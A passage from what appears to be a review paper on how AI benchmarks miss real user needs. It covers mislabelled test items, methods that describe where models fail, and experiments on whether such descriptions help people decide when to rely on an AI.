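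*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the work people do. Agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to occupations in a US government database, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The researchers suspect that benchmark designers favour programming because its results are easy to check.

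Employment is only a rough guide to what people ask AI systems to do. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) instead examined the 100 most common occupational tasks in a dataset of more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude, and sorted them into six kinds of use. Reviewing work, such as finding mistakes in homework or improving the tone of an email, was relevant to tasks that made up 58.9% of the usage they analysed. They found no widely used benchmark for it. A user who relies on a chatbot to proofread a contract would therefore have had little evidence of how well it does this beyond its scores for other skills.

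*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) makes a similar comparison within one subject, between about 6,000 questions that people asked chatbots about climate change and about 3,000 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark based on textbooks. The share of questions about atmospheric science was roughly 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark, which had almost nothing on climate policy or the switch to cleaner energy. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, compared with about 20% of the users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing.

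Even within atmospheric science, Liu and colleagues found that users wanted different kinds of help from those that ClimaQA tested. A high score on ClimaQA could lead a user to trust a model's advice on choosing a heating system, even though the benchmark doesn't test that kind of advice.

Building benchmarks from real conversations doesn't guarantee better coverage. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, which draws on more than a million logged chats. Some of its tasks include earlier turns of the conversation, but it scores only a single response, so it can't show whether a model would recover from a misunderstanding over the next few messages. Real conversations can also contain little of something users need. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used an automated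 analysis to identify the concepts that a collection of chatbot conversations covered worst, which included checks of factual accuracy and consistency.

### Languages with only one or two kinds of test

A benchmark can include a language without testing most of what its speakers would ask. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal et al., 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contained 242 datasets and 219 languages. Of these languages, 48 (22%) appeared in only one dataset, although the paper reports the share as 36–37%.

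The range of tasks was even more uneven. Researchers had tested the ten languages with the most digital resources on a median of 14 kinds of task, but had typically tested the 160 languages with the fewest resources on one to three, most often translation or the classification of short texts. Safety tests in those languages were almost non-existent. People may wrongly believe that a model is competent in a language because it has passed a test in it. Someone who asks for medical advice in that language may be relying on a test that measured only whether the model can tell a positive film review from a negative one.

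Translated datasets can also leave out what matters locally. A set of questions about law or school translated into Swahili, for instance, may still test what an American would ask. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of these entries were translations from English. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 61.4% of benchmarks were not translations. Both figures could be right, because the second is a share of benchmarks, and a single translated benchmark can add dozens of entries to the first count.

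A model may answer legal questions very well in a language that has no legal benchmark, and speakers who assume it doesn't will rely on it too little. Finding out how people act when a system does fail a poorly covered group requires experiments.

### Right answers marked wrong

Besides the faults already described, which keep true failures off a list, wrong grading can add false ones. Miller and Tang report errors in 57% of the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, compared with about 6% of the questions overall. A researcher who looked for subjects where a model's answers were often marked wrong might list virology as a weakness even if most of those answers were correct. The earlier calculation of how much reassurance to take from a failure's absence from a list assumed that every listed failure was real, which may not be true when answer keys are faulty.

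Medical labels can have the same problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined MURA, a dataset of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review showed that only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal. A program that correctly flagged the other 40% would be scored as raising false alarms. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which makes labels based on those reports less accurate.

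The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and writes a fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, it tried to remove faulty tasks by having three software engineers check each one.

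OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

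The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks on which o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. But the 59.4% matters more to anyone writing failure descriptions, because they would start from the tasks the model failed, and more than half of those were faulty. Programmers who read the resulting descriptions might avoid using the model for repairs it could do.

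The same benchmark could also make models look better than they were. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which suggests that the models had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, its reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a feature that the tests required but the description left out.

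This makes later scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's public *SWE-bench Verified* ranking in September 2026, passing 485 of the 500 tasks (97%). It must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found faulty, even if all 15 of its failures were among them. It may have guessed the missing requirements or learned them in training, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to a programmer with an unpublished bug, because only the ability to guess well would help.

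Tests can also be too lenient. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. They would have rejected many of them. The maintainers worked on only three of the 12 projects, so the result may not hold for the rest. But a programmer who assumed that any fix that passed was ready to use would over-rely on the model, and a list of failures based on the same tests would omit the fixes that maintainers would reject.

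## Tests of the methods that find and describe failures

Even if a dataset contains the right inputs and the model's answers are graded correctly, users learn nothing from it until someone describes the wrong answers in words, usually with the help of software. In tests so far, many of these descriptions were false or too vague to guide users.

### From wrong answers to a sentence

The software first converts each input into an embedding, a long list of numbers produced by a trained model. Similar inputs get similar lists, so we can treat the lists as points in space and measure the distance between them. Some models, such as CLIP, place images and text in the same space, so the phrase "a road at night" is close to photographs of roads at night.

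A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of nearby points that include many errors. Researchers call this step slice discovery. A person or a language model looks at examples from each group and describes what they have in common. Some methods then revise the description by searching for examples that contradict it.

Mozannar and colleagues' method, IntegrAI, includes all of these steps. It looks for groups of examples on which untaught users misjudge when to use the AI, so it needs the correct answer, the AI's answer and a person's unaided answer for each example. The best decision is to use the AI if the AI is right and the person is wrong, and to ignore it otherwise.

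Each group consists of the points within a certain distance of a centre. An example with embedding *e* and AI output *a* belongs to the group if:

‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*

Here *c* is the centre, *γ* is the radius, and *w* is a list of weights that lets the group extend further in some directions than in others. The software adjusts all three to find the group that would most improve on users' current decisions, and it penalises groups that break limits on size and on agreement, which is the share of a group's examples that have the same best decision. When Mozannar and colleagues tested whether IntegrAI could recover known groups, they set the size limits at 1% and 20% of the dataset and the minimum agreement at 80%.

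These limits keep a group specific enough to describe and consistent enough for a single piece of advice, but they can also rule out useful advice. For example, if the AI is right and people are wrong on 70% of a group's examples, advising people to use the AI there would help, but the group falls short of the agreement limit.

IntegrAI describes groups using text, so images must first be captioned. It gives a language model 15 captions from inside a group and five from outside it, and the model writes a description intended to distinguish them. The software embeds this description and finds two counterexamples: the example outside the group most similar to the description, and the example inside the group least similar to it. The language model uses both to rewrite the description, and the cycle repeats.

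Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of empty highways at night. The first description covers the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of cars, because captions mention only cars that are present. The software then finds a photograph outside the group whose caption describes a busy city street at night. After two rounds of revision, the description includes the word "uncongested".

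They also tested the method on groups of photographs that share one object. For photographs of apples, the language model wrote "fruit" when it saw examples only from inside the group, and "apple" when it also saw examples from outside. The average benefit was less clear, because the score for similarity to the correct word rose from 65.1 to at most 68.0 out of 100, with standard errors of about 3.

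### Groups that help without matching the real ones

A good description of the wrong group is still misleading, so Mozannar and colleagues tested the groups themselves. They simulated people and AI systems with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that is good at daytime photographs and bad at highways. They then compared the groups that IntegrAI found with the true ones, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. On exam questions, IntegrAI scored 0.17 and DOMINO, an earlier slice-discovery method, scored 0.11. IntegrAI scored 0.07 to DOMINO's 0.04 on everyday photographs, and 0.02 to DOMINO's 0.05 on road photographs.

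Even so, such groups can improve decisions. In another test on road photographs, with looser limits, following the advice for ten IntegrAI groups gave an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 18.9% for groups from DOMINO. However, software assigned the photographs to groups by measuring distances between embeddings, whereas a user must recognise a group from the sentence describing it.

### Descriptions checked on new photographs

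A description can fit every example in a group and still be false, because the model may do well on other inputs that fit it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, then applied DOMINO and another method, PLANESPOT, to its results for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Both methods cluster embeddings and take the model's errors into account, but their embeddings and clustering algorithms differ. Each produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more sets of photographs by choosing at random from the model's errors.

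The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, with a red border around those where the model had missed the object. For each set, they described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on and marked the photographs that matched their description. Three participants described each set, which gave 180 descriptions, 120 of them for the 40 slices from DOMINO and PLANESPOT.

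For each description, the researchers then collected a new sample of up to 40 photographs that fitted it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on this sample was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to check only 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Average number of photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
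|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PLANESPOT | 49% | 12.8 |
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |

DOMINO's lead over random errors was statistically significant, but PLANESPOT's was not. Even with DOMINO, about one in four descriptions were of a kind of photograph on which the model did not perform much worse than usual.

The number of photographs that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06), so counting them was a poor way to check it. For DOMINO and PLANESPOT together, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions.

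Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods select the errors from a larger group and leave out its successes. Suppose a model finds 80% of the giraffes in a dataset, including 160 of the 200 that stand among trees. A slice made up of 20 of the 40 it missed would look consistent, and people would describe it as "giraffes among trees". But the model is no worse at finding giraffes among trees than other giraffes.

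Participants often disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the 40 slices, such as one they all called broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. The warning that users receive may therefore depend on who wrote it. The study involved one small image model, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots, but software that searches for errors could pick a misleading sample of text just as easily.

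### Descriptions checked on new examples written for the purpose

Johnson and colleagues could not check 44 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs. Researchers can avoid this shortage by generating examples, as Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) did in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* to test the part of CLIP that embeds text. They searched two collections of sentences for pairs that differ in meaning but that CLIP embeds almost identically, such as sentences describing a shelf with a few books and a shelf with many. GPT-4 described 14 kinds of failure based on these pairs, then wrote 82 new pairs from each description. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, CLIP embedded the two sentences almost identically in at least half of the new pairs.

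The choice of collection affected which failures were found. Only the image captions in COCO revealed that CLIP confuses past, present and future, and only the sentences in the SNLI collection revealed that it confuses numbers. A developer who searched only COCO would have missed the problem with numbers, however good the descriptions were.

*TRUE* (2026) presents a test of whether a described feature causes a language model's errors. The test adds the feature to problems that the model solved and removes or simplifies it in problems that the model failed. If the description is right, the first change should produce errors and the second should prevent them. Neither kind of test shows how often users will encounter the failure, because the generated questions don't come from real work.

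### Descriptions compared with known failures

Researchers can also skip the embeddings, because language models can read long lists of questions. In a method they call Direct, Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the questions that a model got wrong and asked what those questions had in common. They told it to name specific characteristics and avoid vague words such as "complex".

Direct does not use the questions the model got right, so it can mistake a common feature for a weakness. Suppose 70% of the questions in a dataset are word problems, and the model gets 20% of questions wrong whether or not they are word problems. About 70% of its errors will then be on word problems, and a language model given only the errors may report word problems as a weakness.

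D5, a method for describing how two collections of text differ, offers some protection against descriptions that fit the right cases as often as the wrong ones. Stringham and colleagues adapted it to compare the cases a model got wrong with those it got right. GPT-4o proposes descriptions of the wrong cases, then checks each description against individual examples from both collections. The description "word problems" would fit 70% of each collection, so D5 should reject it.

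The researchers compared both methods with IntegrAI and with a method that uses mapper graphs and merges overlapping clusters as long as this raises the product of error coverage and error ratio. Each method had to rediscover failures that the researchers already knew from labels in the data. Each known failure was a subject in MMLU or a curriculum standard in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems. There were one to seven known failures, depending on the model and dataset.

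The language model o3-mini rated how well each description matched each known failure, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Each known failure kept its highest rating, and the method's score was the average of these ratings. A person also rated the Direct descriptions, and their scores differed from o3-mini's by 0.05 points on average.

| Method | MathCAMPS, up to five models | MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo |
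|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.86–3.92 | 4.40–4.47 | 2.17–3.50 |
| D5 | 1.33–3.43 | 2.93 | 1.50–2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 2.71–3.25 | 2.40–3.07 | 2.67–2.83 |
| Mapper graphs | 3.00–3.67 | 3.80–4.53 | 1.67–1.83 |

Direct's best score on MathCAMPS was close to 4, and IntegrAI did not score above 3.25 on any dataset. D5 could compare the errors with right answers, but it scored higher than Direct in only one of 14 comparisons, on Claude 3 Sonnet's errors in MathCAMPS (3.29 against 2.86).

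The scores above 4 on MMLU mathematics are weaker evidence than they seem, because all five mathematics subjects had error ratios above the cut-off. A method could therefore score well by naming the kinds of question in the dataset, without finding anything that separates wrong answers from right ones. This may also have put D5 at a disadvantage, because its wrong and right cases came from the same five subjects.

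Stringham and colleagues read examples to find out what the scores mean in practice. Descriptions that score 4 generally have enough detail to teach. Those that score 3 often leave out something essential and can mislead, and those that score 2 are too far from the real failure to be useful.

One known failure was multiplying and dividing fractions. A description that scored 4 mentioned multiplication or division with a mix of fractions and whole numbers. A description that scored 3 mentioned word problems with a series of operations on fractions, so a user could not tell which operations were the problem. A description that scored 2 mentioned addition and subtraction. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI scored 3 with a description that began "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which fits almost any hard mathematics question.

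An average score of 3 can also hide a failure that a method missed entirely. For example, a method averages 3 if it describes one of two known failures perfectly and misses the other.

Giving the methods the model's written reasoning along with the questions had mixed effects. On Claude 3 Opus's MathCAMPS errors, D5's score fell from 3.33 to 2.42. Where scores fell, Stringham and colleagues noticed more descriptions about a problem's complexity or number of steps, and fewer about its topic.

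The test counts only labelled failures, so a true description of any other weakness does not raise a method's score, and a false description does not lower it if another description matches the known failure. The researchers also gave D5 and IntegrAI the number of failures to look for, which nobody knows for a new model.

Some of the known failures may not be real. One of the two known failures in the health questions was in virology, where faulty grading could explain many of the apparent errors.

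The newest model studied was GPT-4o, from 2024. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so these methods would have fewer examples to work from. A pattern in a dozen errors is more likely to arise by chance than a pattern in several hundred.

### Grouping errors by how or where models fail

Embeddings of questions tend to group errors by topic, but a model may make the same kind of mistake in several topics or different kinds in one. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that groups errors by how the model failed. A language model describes what went wrong in each answer, and the tool embeds that description together with the question.

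ProbeLLM also writes its own questions and checks their answers with web searches and code. Some questions explore new topics, while others vary a question that the tested model has already failed. To describe a cluster of errors, a language model reads typical errors from its centre and errors from its edge. Each error from the edge comes with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly, to show where the failure stops.

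One of the resulting descriptions concerns calculations on 32-bit numbers, the format in which computers store many whole numbers. The model makes a small error in one step, such as shifting the digits one place too far, and carries it through every later step. Five computer science students rated ProbeLLM's descriptions 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. They read the descriptions alongside examples of the failures, so their ratings do not show whether they could have predicted new failures.

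Across the five models for which the paper reports the figure, 32% to 51% of failures did not fit any cluster, so a list based on the clusters would leave them out. ProbeLLM also started from text benchmarks and used only questions with definite answers, so it would not have found that the shopkeeper's chatbot miscounts mugs in photographs.

A description of how a model fails may help a developer, who can inspect the faulty calculation, more than a user, who has only the question when deciding whether to rely on the model. The failures of newer models may also be less relevant to most people. ProbeLLM found 16 clusters of failures for GPT-3.5-turbo but only five for GPT-5.2, one of which concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

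*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions mainly by which models fail them. Saban collected results for 18 models on six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each question has a row showing which models passed and which failed, and questions with similar rows form a cluster. More than half of the entries were missing, so Saban filled them with each model's average. The method produced 25 clusters, most of which mixed questions from different benchmarks, such as science questions with school mathematics. GPT-5.4 wrote a label for each cluster after reading five examples.

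Questions that the same models fail may have nothing else in common that a person could recognise. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, Saban had a second language model judge whether sampled questions matched their cluster's label. The second model accepted 93.3% of the questions in the arithmetic clusters, but only 54.7% overall and 30% in parts of the largest cluster. A user who had only the label would probably also struggle to apply it.

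Faulty grading may also have created some of the clusters. At least one of the four leading models failed 491 of the 500 basic Python tasks. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions, while the older Llama 3 70B failed only 7%. Grading faults seem more likely than real weaknesses to explain these results. In a separate set of conversations, only GPT-5.4 failed a cluster of 21 tasks, and Saban suspects the test software was responsible.

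The clusters could still help developers keep a list of failures up to date. Saban removed one model at a time, built the clusters from the others, and estimated how the clusters ranked in difficulty for the removed model. With 50 questions spread across the clusters, the estimated ranking had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 questions chosen at random.

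Neither paper tested whether its descriptions help users decide when to rely on an AI. Saban's study had no human participants, and ProbeLLM's annotators assessed only its questions, answers, clusters and descriptions.

### How faulty descriptions could mislead users

If a failure description is too broad, such as "complex mathematical problem-solving", people who follow it will under-rely on the AI. Others may ignore it because it is so broad, and keep over-relying on the AI for problems it gets wrong.

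A description that is too narrow leaves out other inputs on which the AI fails. For example, one description of Claude 3 Opus's errors in MathCAMPS was "requires addition of fractions", although the model was weak at all four operations with fractions. Users would know to check its additions of fractions but might accept its multiplications. They might check multiplications less than before if they took the omission as a sign that the model was good at them.

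A single false description can cause both under-reliance and over-reliance. If the model actually fails on partly hidden giraffes, a warning about giraffes among trees will lead users to reject good results for fully visible giraffes near trees and accept bad ones for giraffes half hidden behind a building. IntegrAI also describes groups on which people should use the AI more, and a false description of such a group would directly encourage over-reliance.

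Some failure descriptions are true, but users cannot apply them because they cannot tell which inputs fit. For example, a user warned that a model sometimes loses track of a step in a long calculation still cannot tell which calculations this will affect. Users may ignore the warning and rely on the model as much as before, or they may guess which inputs it covers and end up trusting wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones.

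One description can have several of these faults. The warning about word problems with a series of operations on fractions is too broad because it includes addition, and too narrow because it leaves out calculations written only in numbers. A user who followed it might reject a correct sum in a recipe question and accept a wrong answer to ⅔ ÷ ⅘.

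## Experiments that teach users where a model fails

Users benefit from a failure description only if they notice that it applies to the current input, act on it, and do better than the AI would have. Three research teams tested whether people do this after learning about a particular system's failures. Their results disagree, partly because the teams measured different things.

### Descriptions shown beside each item

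Cabrera and colleagues displayed a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" beside each item of a kind the AI often got wrong. Participants therefore did not have to remember the descriptions or work out which items they applied to.

The researchers randomly assigned 225 online workers to one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, labelling satellite images, or identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with descriptions. They excluded 16 people from the analysis because 13 failed an attention check and three scored below 10%.

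Each participant labelled 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could set the number of wrong answers in advance. It was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten from groups that had descriptions. Its accuracy was therefore 73%, although the instructions listed it as 90%. The groups with descriptions were short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks, clouds and glaciers, meadows and golf courses, two species of wren, and two species of woodpecker.

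The table lists the statistically significant differences in accuracy.

| Task | All 30 items | Items with descriptions | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Descriptions beat no AI | None | AI with and without descriptions beat no AI |
| Satellite images | None | None | AI with and without descriptions beat no AI |
| Birds | Descriptions beat no AI | Woodpeckers only: descriptions and no AI both beat AI alone | AI with and without descriptions beat no AI |

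People with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds, based on the midpoints of the published ranges. The researchers had predicted that people with descriptions would also outperform people who saw only the AI's answers, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those two groups in any task. Much of the gain over working alone could therefore come from having the AI's answers, with or without descriptions.

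The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but they did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were wrong four times out of five. People who also saw the descriptions avoided this over-reliance.

In the review task, the descriptions did not significantly change participants' accuracy on the reviews they covered. The researchers suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have labelled 26 of the 30 reviews correctly (87%). Participants with descriptions averaged about 70%, slightly less than they would have scored by accepting every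 answer.

The descriptions helped little on satellite images. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and people using the AI could spot its mistakes without a warning.

### Did descriptions change reliance on the other items?

Cabrera and colleagues also report that people who saw descriptions relied on the AI more for the other 20 items than people who saw only its answers. They had not expected this effect, and they say it was more consistent than the correction of known failures. It would be evidence against the fall-back rule, which assumes that people treat unlisted inputs as they did before, and would make harm from a partial list more likely.

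Their statistics do not establish the effect. On the other 20 items, the significant differences are all between people with an AI and people without one. The paper states that the two groups with an AI did not differ significantly for birds, and reports no significant difference between them in the other tasks. The published ranges imply that descriptions added about 7 points on reviews, with a margin of error of roughly 10, and about 1 point on satellite images. These gains are in the direction the paper claims, but they could be due to chance.

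The researchers measured accuracy on these items, not how often people agreed with the AI. The two are almost the same here because the AI was right about 19 of the 20. So each participant saw only one wrong answer without a description, and the paper does not report how often people accepted it. Even if people did rely on the AI more, the experiment could not show whether that would be dangerous.

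The researchers suggest that the effect occurs because an AI seems more reliable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. Questionnaire responses did not support this explanation. People given descriptions of the AI's failures did not rate it as significantly more helpful or trustworthy, and they were no more eager to use it again. However, people can rely on a system more without saying that they trust it more.

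The descriptions in this experiment covered seven of the AI's eight errors, an error coverage of 87.5%. By the condition derived earlier, users would have to leave eight times as many answers unchecked before such a list did harm. Someone who used to miss a quarter of the AI's errors could stop checking the answers the list doesn't cover and still miss fewer errors. Real lists can cover far less, such as 11.2% for GPT-4o in school mathematics, so the experiment provides little evidence about how safe they are.

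### Lessons that users write for themselves

Outside experiments, users rarely see a description of a model's failures next to an input it applies to, so they have to learn the descriptions beforehand and recognise when they apply. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could work out an AI's strengths and weaknesses from examples.

Participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they could give their own answer or press a button to let the AI answer. They could not see the AI's answer first, so they had to decide based on what they had learned about the AI. The AI was simulated, and it was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or politics, and always wrong on the others.

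During teaching, 50 online workers answered nine questions, each on a different topic. After each one they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and ten words typical of similar passages. They then wrote a lesson about when to use the AI, and their lessons stayed on screen during a test of 15 more questions.

Only 25 of the 50 people wrote correct lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question or answer. One wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a comparison group of 50, who learned from examples chosen by a different method and saw no contrasting examples, 14 wrote correct lessons.

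The researchers scored answers by how much their words overlapped with the correct answer. Taught workers averaged 58.2 out of 100, and an untaught group of 50 averaged 57.6. The comparison favored the untaught group because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Workers with correct lessons averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those with incorrect ones. The lessons may not have caused the difference, since people who work out the right lesson may also read passages more carefully.

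Even workers who wrote correct lessons often failed to follow them. Anyone who used the AI only on the topics where it was good would have scored close to 100 on the questions they gave it. Workers with correct lessons averaged 53.4 on those questions, not much better than the AI's overall score of 46.7, which they could have expected from giving it questions at random. They averaged 73.9 on the questions they answered themselves, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group.

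Two of the 11 topics never came up in teaching, so the study is also a small test of how people handle unlisted inputs. On those topics, taught workers let the AI answer 47% of questions and untaught workers 43%, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. The result is compatible with the fall-back rule, but also with teaching having substantially raised or lowered reliance on the AI for those topics.

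### Lessons written in advance

Half of the participants could not write a correct lesson, so in their 2023 study Mozannar and colleagues had their IntegrAI software write one for each group of inputs it found.

Every lesson began with one example. The user answered it with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the wider group the example came from, with advice to use or ignore the AI and figures for how well people and the AI did on that group. They could also look through more examples from the group. Afterwards, users repeated the lessons whose examples they had got wrong.

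The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which also explained its answers. In some conditions, participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each test item that belonged to one of the groups.

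| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: pressed "Use AI" | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: pressed "Use AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |
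| Person with AI, after lessons, and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights from 77.2% to 82.6%. The paper reports this gain as both 5.2 and 5.4 points, and the table supports 5.4. With 50 people in each condition, the gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). The standard errors suggest a true gain of about 2 to 9 points.

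Everyone, including the people who got no lessons, first read a card that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph, such as 83% for those without cars and 62% for those with one to four traffic lights. The experiment therefore tests what lessons add to a short written list. Part of that list was useless for the task, which was to decide whether a photograph contained any traffic lights, because people would need to know the answer already to use a figure that depends on how many there are.

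It is also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Other participants practised with feedback on examples from groups that DOMINO had found, without reading descriptions or advice, and scored 80.4%. The researchers conclude that familiarity with the task does not explain the gain from lessons, because these participants did not do significantly better than people without lessons. But their score was also not clearly different from that of people with lessons, since the gap was 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9.

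People pressed "Use AI" more often after the lessons, so part of the gain may come from less under-reliance. Separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong would settle this, but the paper does not report them. Button presses also undercount reliance, because participants could see the AI's answer and enter it themselves.

Adding recommendations to the lessons did not help. Participants who received both lessons and recommendations pressed the button for two thirds of the photographs, and their accuracy was close to the AI's.

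On exam questions, the lessons had no detectable effect. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons could add little because GPT-3.5-turbo was 20 points more accurate than people working alone. Its explanations also often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a statement that the question lacked enough information. Users could take these as a warning without having learned any failure descriptions.

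### Testing whether users can predict failures

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the exam-question lessons had taught people something the final scores did not show. In a December 2025 study, they repeated the experiment with the same kinds of question and the same descriptions, but did not ask participants to answer the questions. Participants only said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain.

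The 20 participants made this choice for 20 questions, went through the lessons, and then made it again for the same questions in a random order. Scores rose for 18 participants. The researchers report a p-value of 0.0009 and an effect size of 0.88, which they call large. These two figures are consistent if the effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. If so, it can't be compared with effect sizes from studies that compare separate groups of people.

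The results varied widely by subject.

| Questions | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| No matching description | 0% | 63% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

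Participants improved on nine subjects, and the descriptions mentioned all but business ethics. They got worse on the four subjects at the bottom of the table, which the descriptions did not mention. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions to subjects they did not fit. According to one description, the AI did well on questions related to sociology, and participants may have extended this to moral scenarios. Before the lessons, they predicted the AI would fail on 16 of the questions about moral scenarios, and afterwards on only three.

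The opposite happened with statistics and machine learning. The number of questions on which people expected the AI to succeed fell from 16 to 10 in statistics and from 7 to 2 in machine learning, possibly because one description warned about mathematics and quantitative calculations. If people had acted on these beliefs, the same lessons would have led them to rely on the AI too much for moral scenarios and too little for statistics.

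This is evidence against the fall-back rule. When no description mentioned a subject, people seem to have used the closest one. A list can therefore mislead users about an unlisted input either because they apply a similar entry to it or because its absence from the list reassures them.

### How the predictions were scored

The overall improvement is weaker evidence than its effect size suggests. Notes in the appendix to Stringham and colleagues' paper indicate that a choice counted as correct if it agreed with the lessons. The score therefore seems to measure how well people applied the descriptions, not whether they could tell which questions GPT-3.5-turbo would get wrong, so someone could score well by applying a false description.

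The researchers also added questions that fitted no description, apparently five of the 20. The correct choice for these seems to have been "uncertain", an option whose purpose was explained during the practice stage. None of the participants' answers to them counted as correct before the lessons, and 63% did afterwards. An improvement of 63 points on a quarter of the questions raises the average score by about 16 points. The average gain was 20 points for participants without a graduate background in computer science and 11 points for those with one, so the added questions could account for most or all of the improvement.

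Users of any partial list of failure descriptions need to recognise when no description fits, which the participants failed to do with moral scenarios. But learning to answer "uncertain" in that case is different from learning where a model fails.

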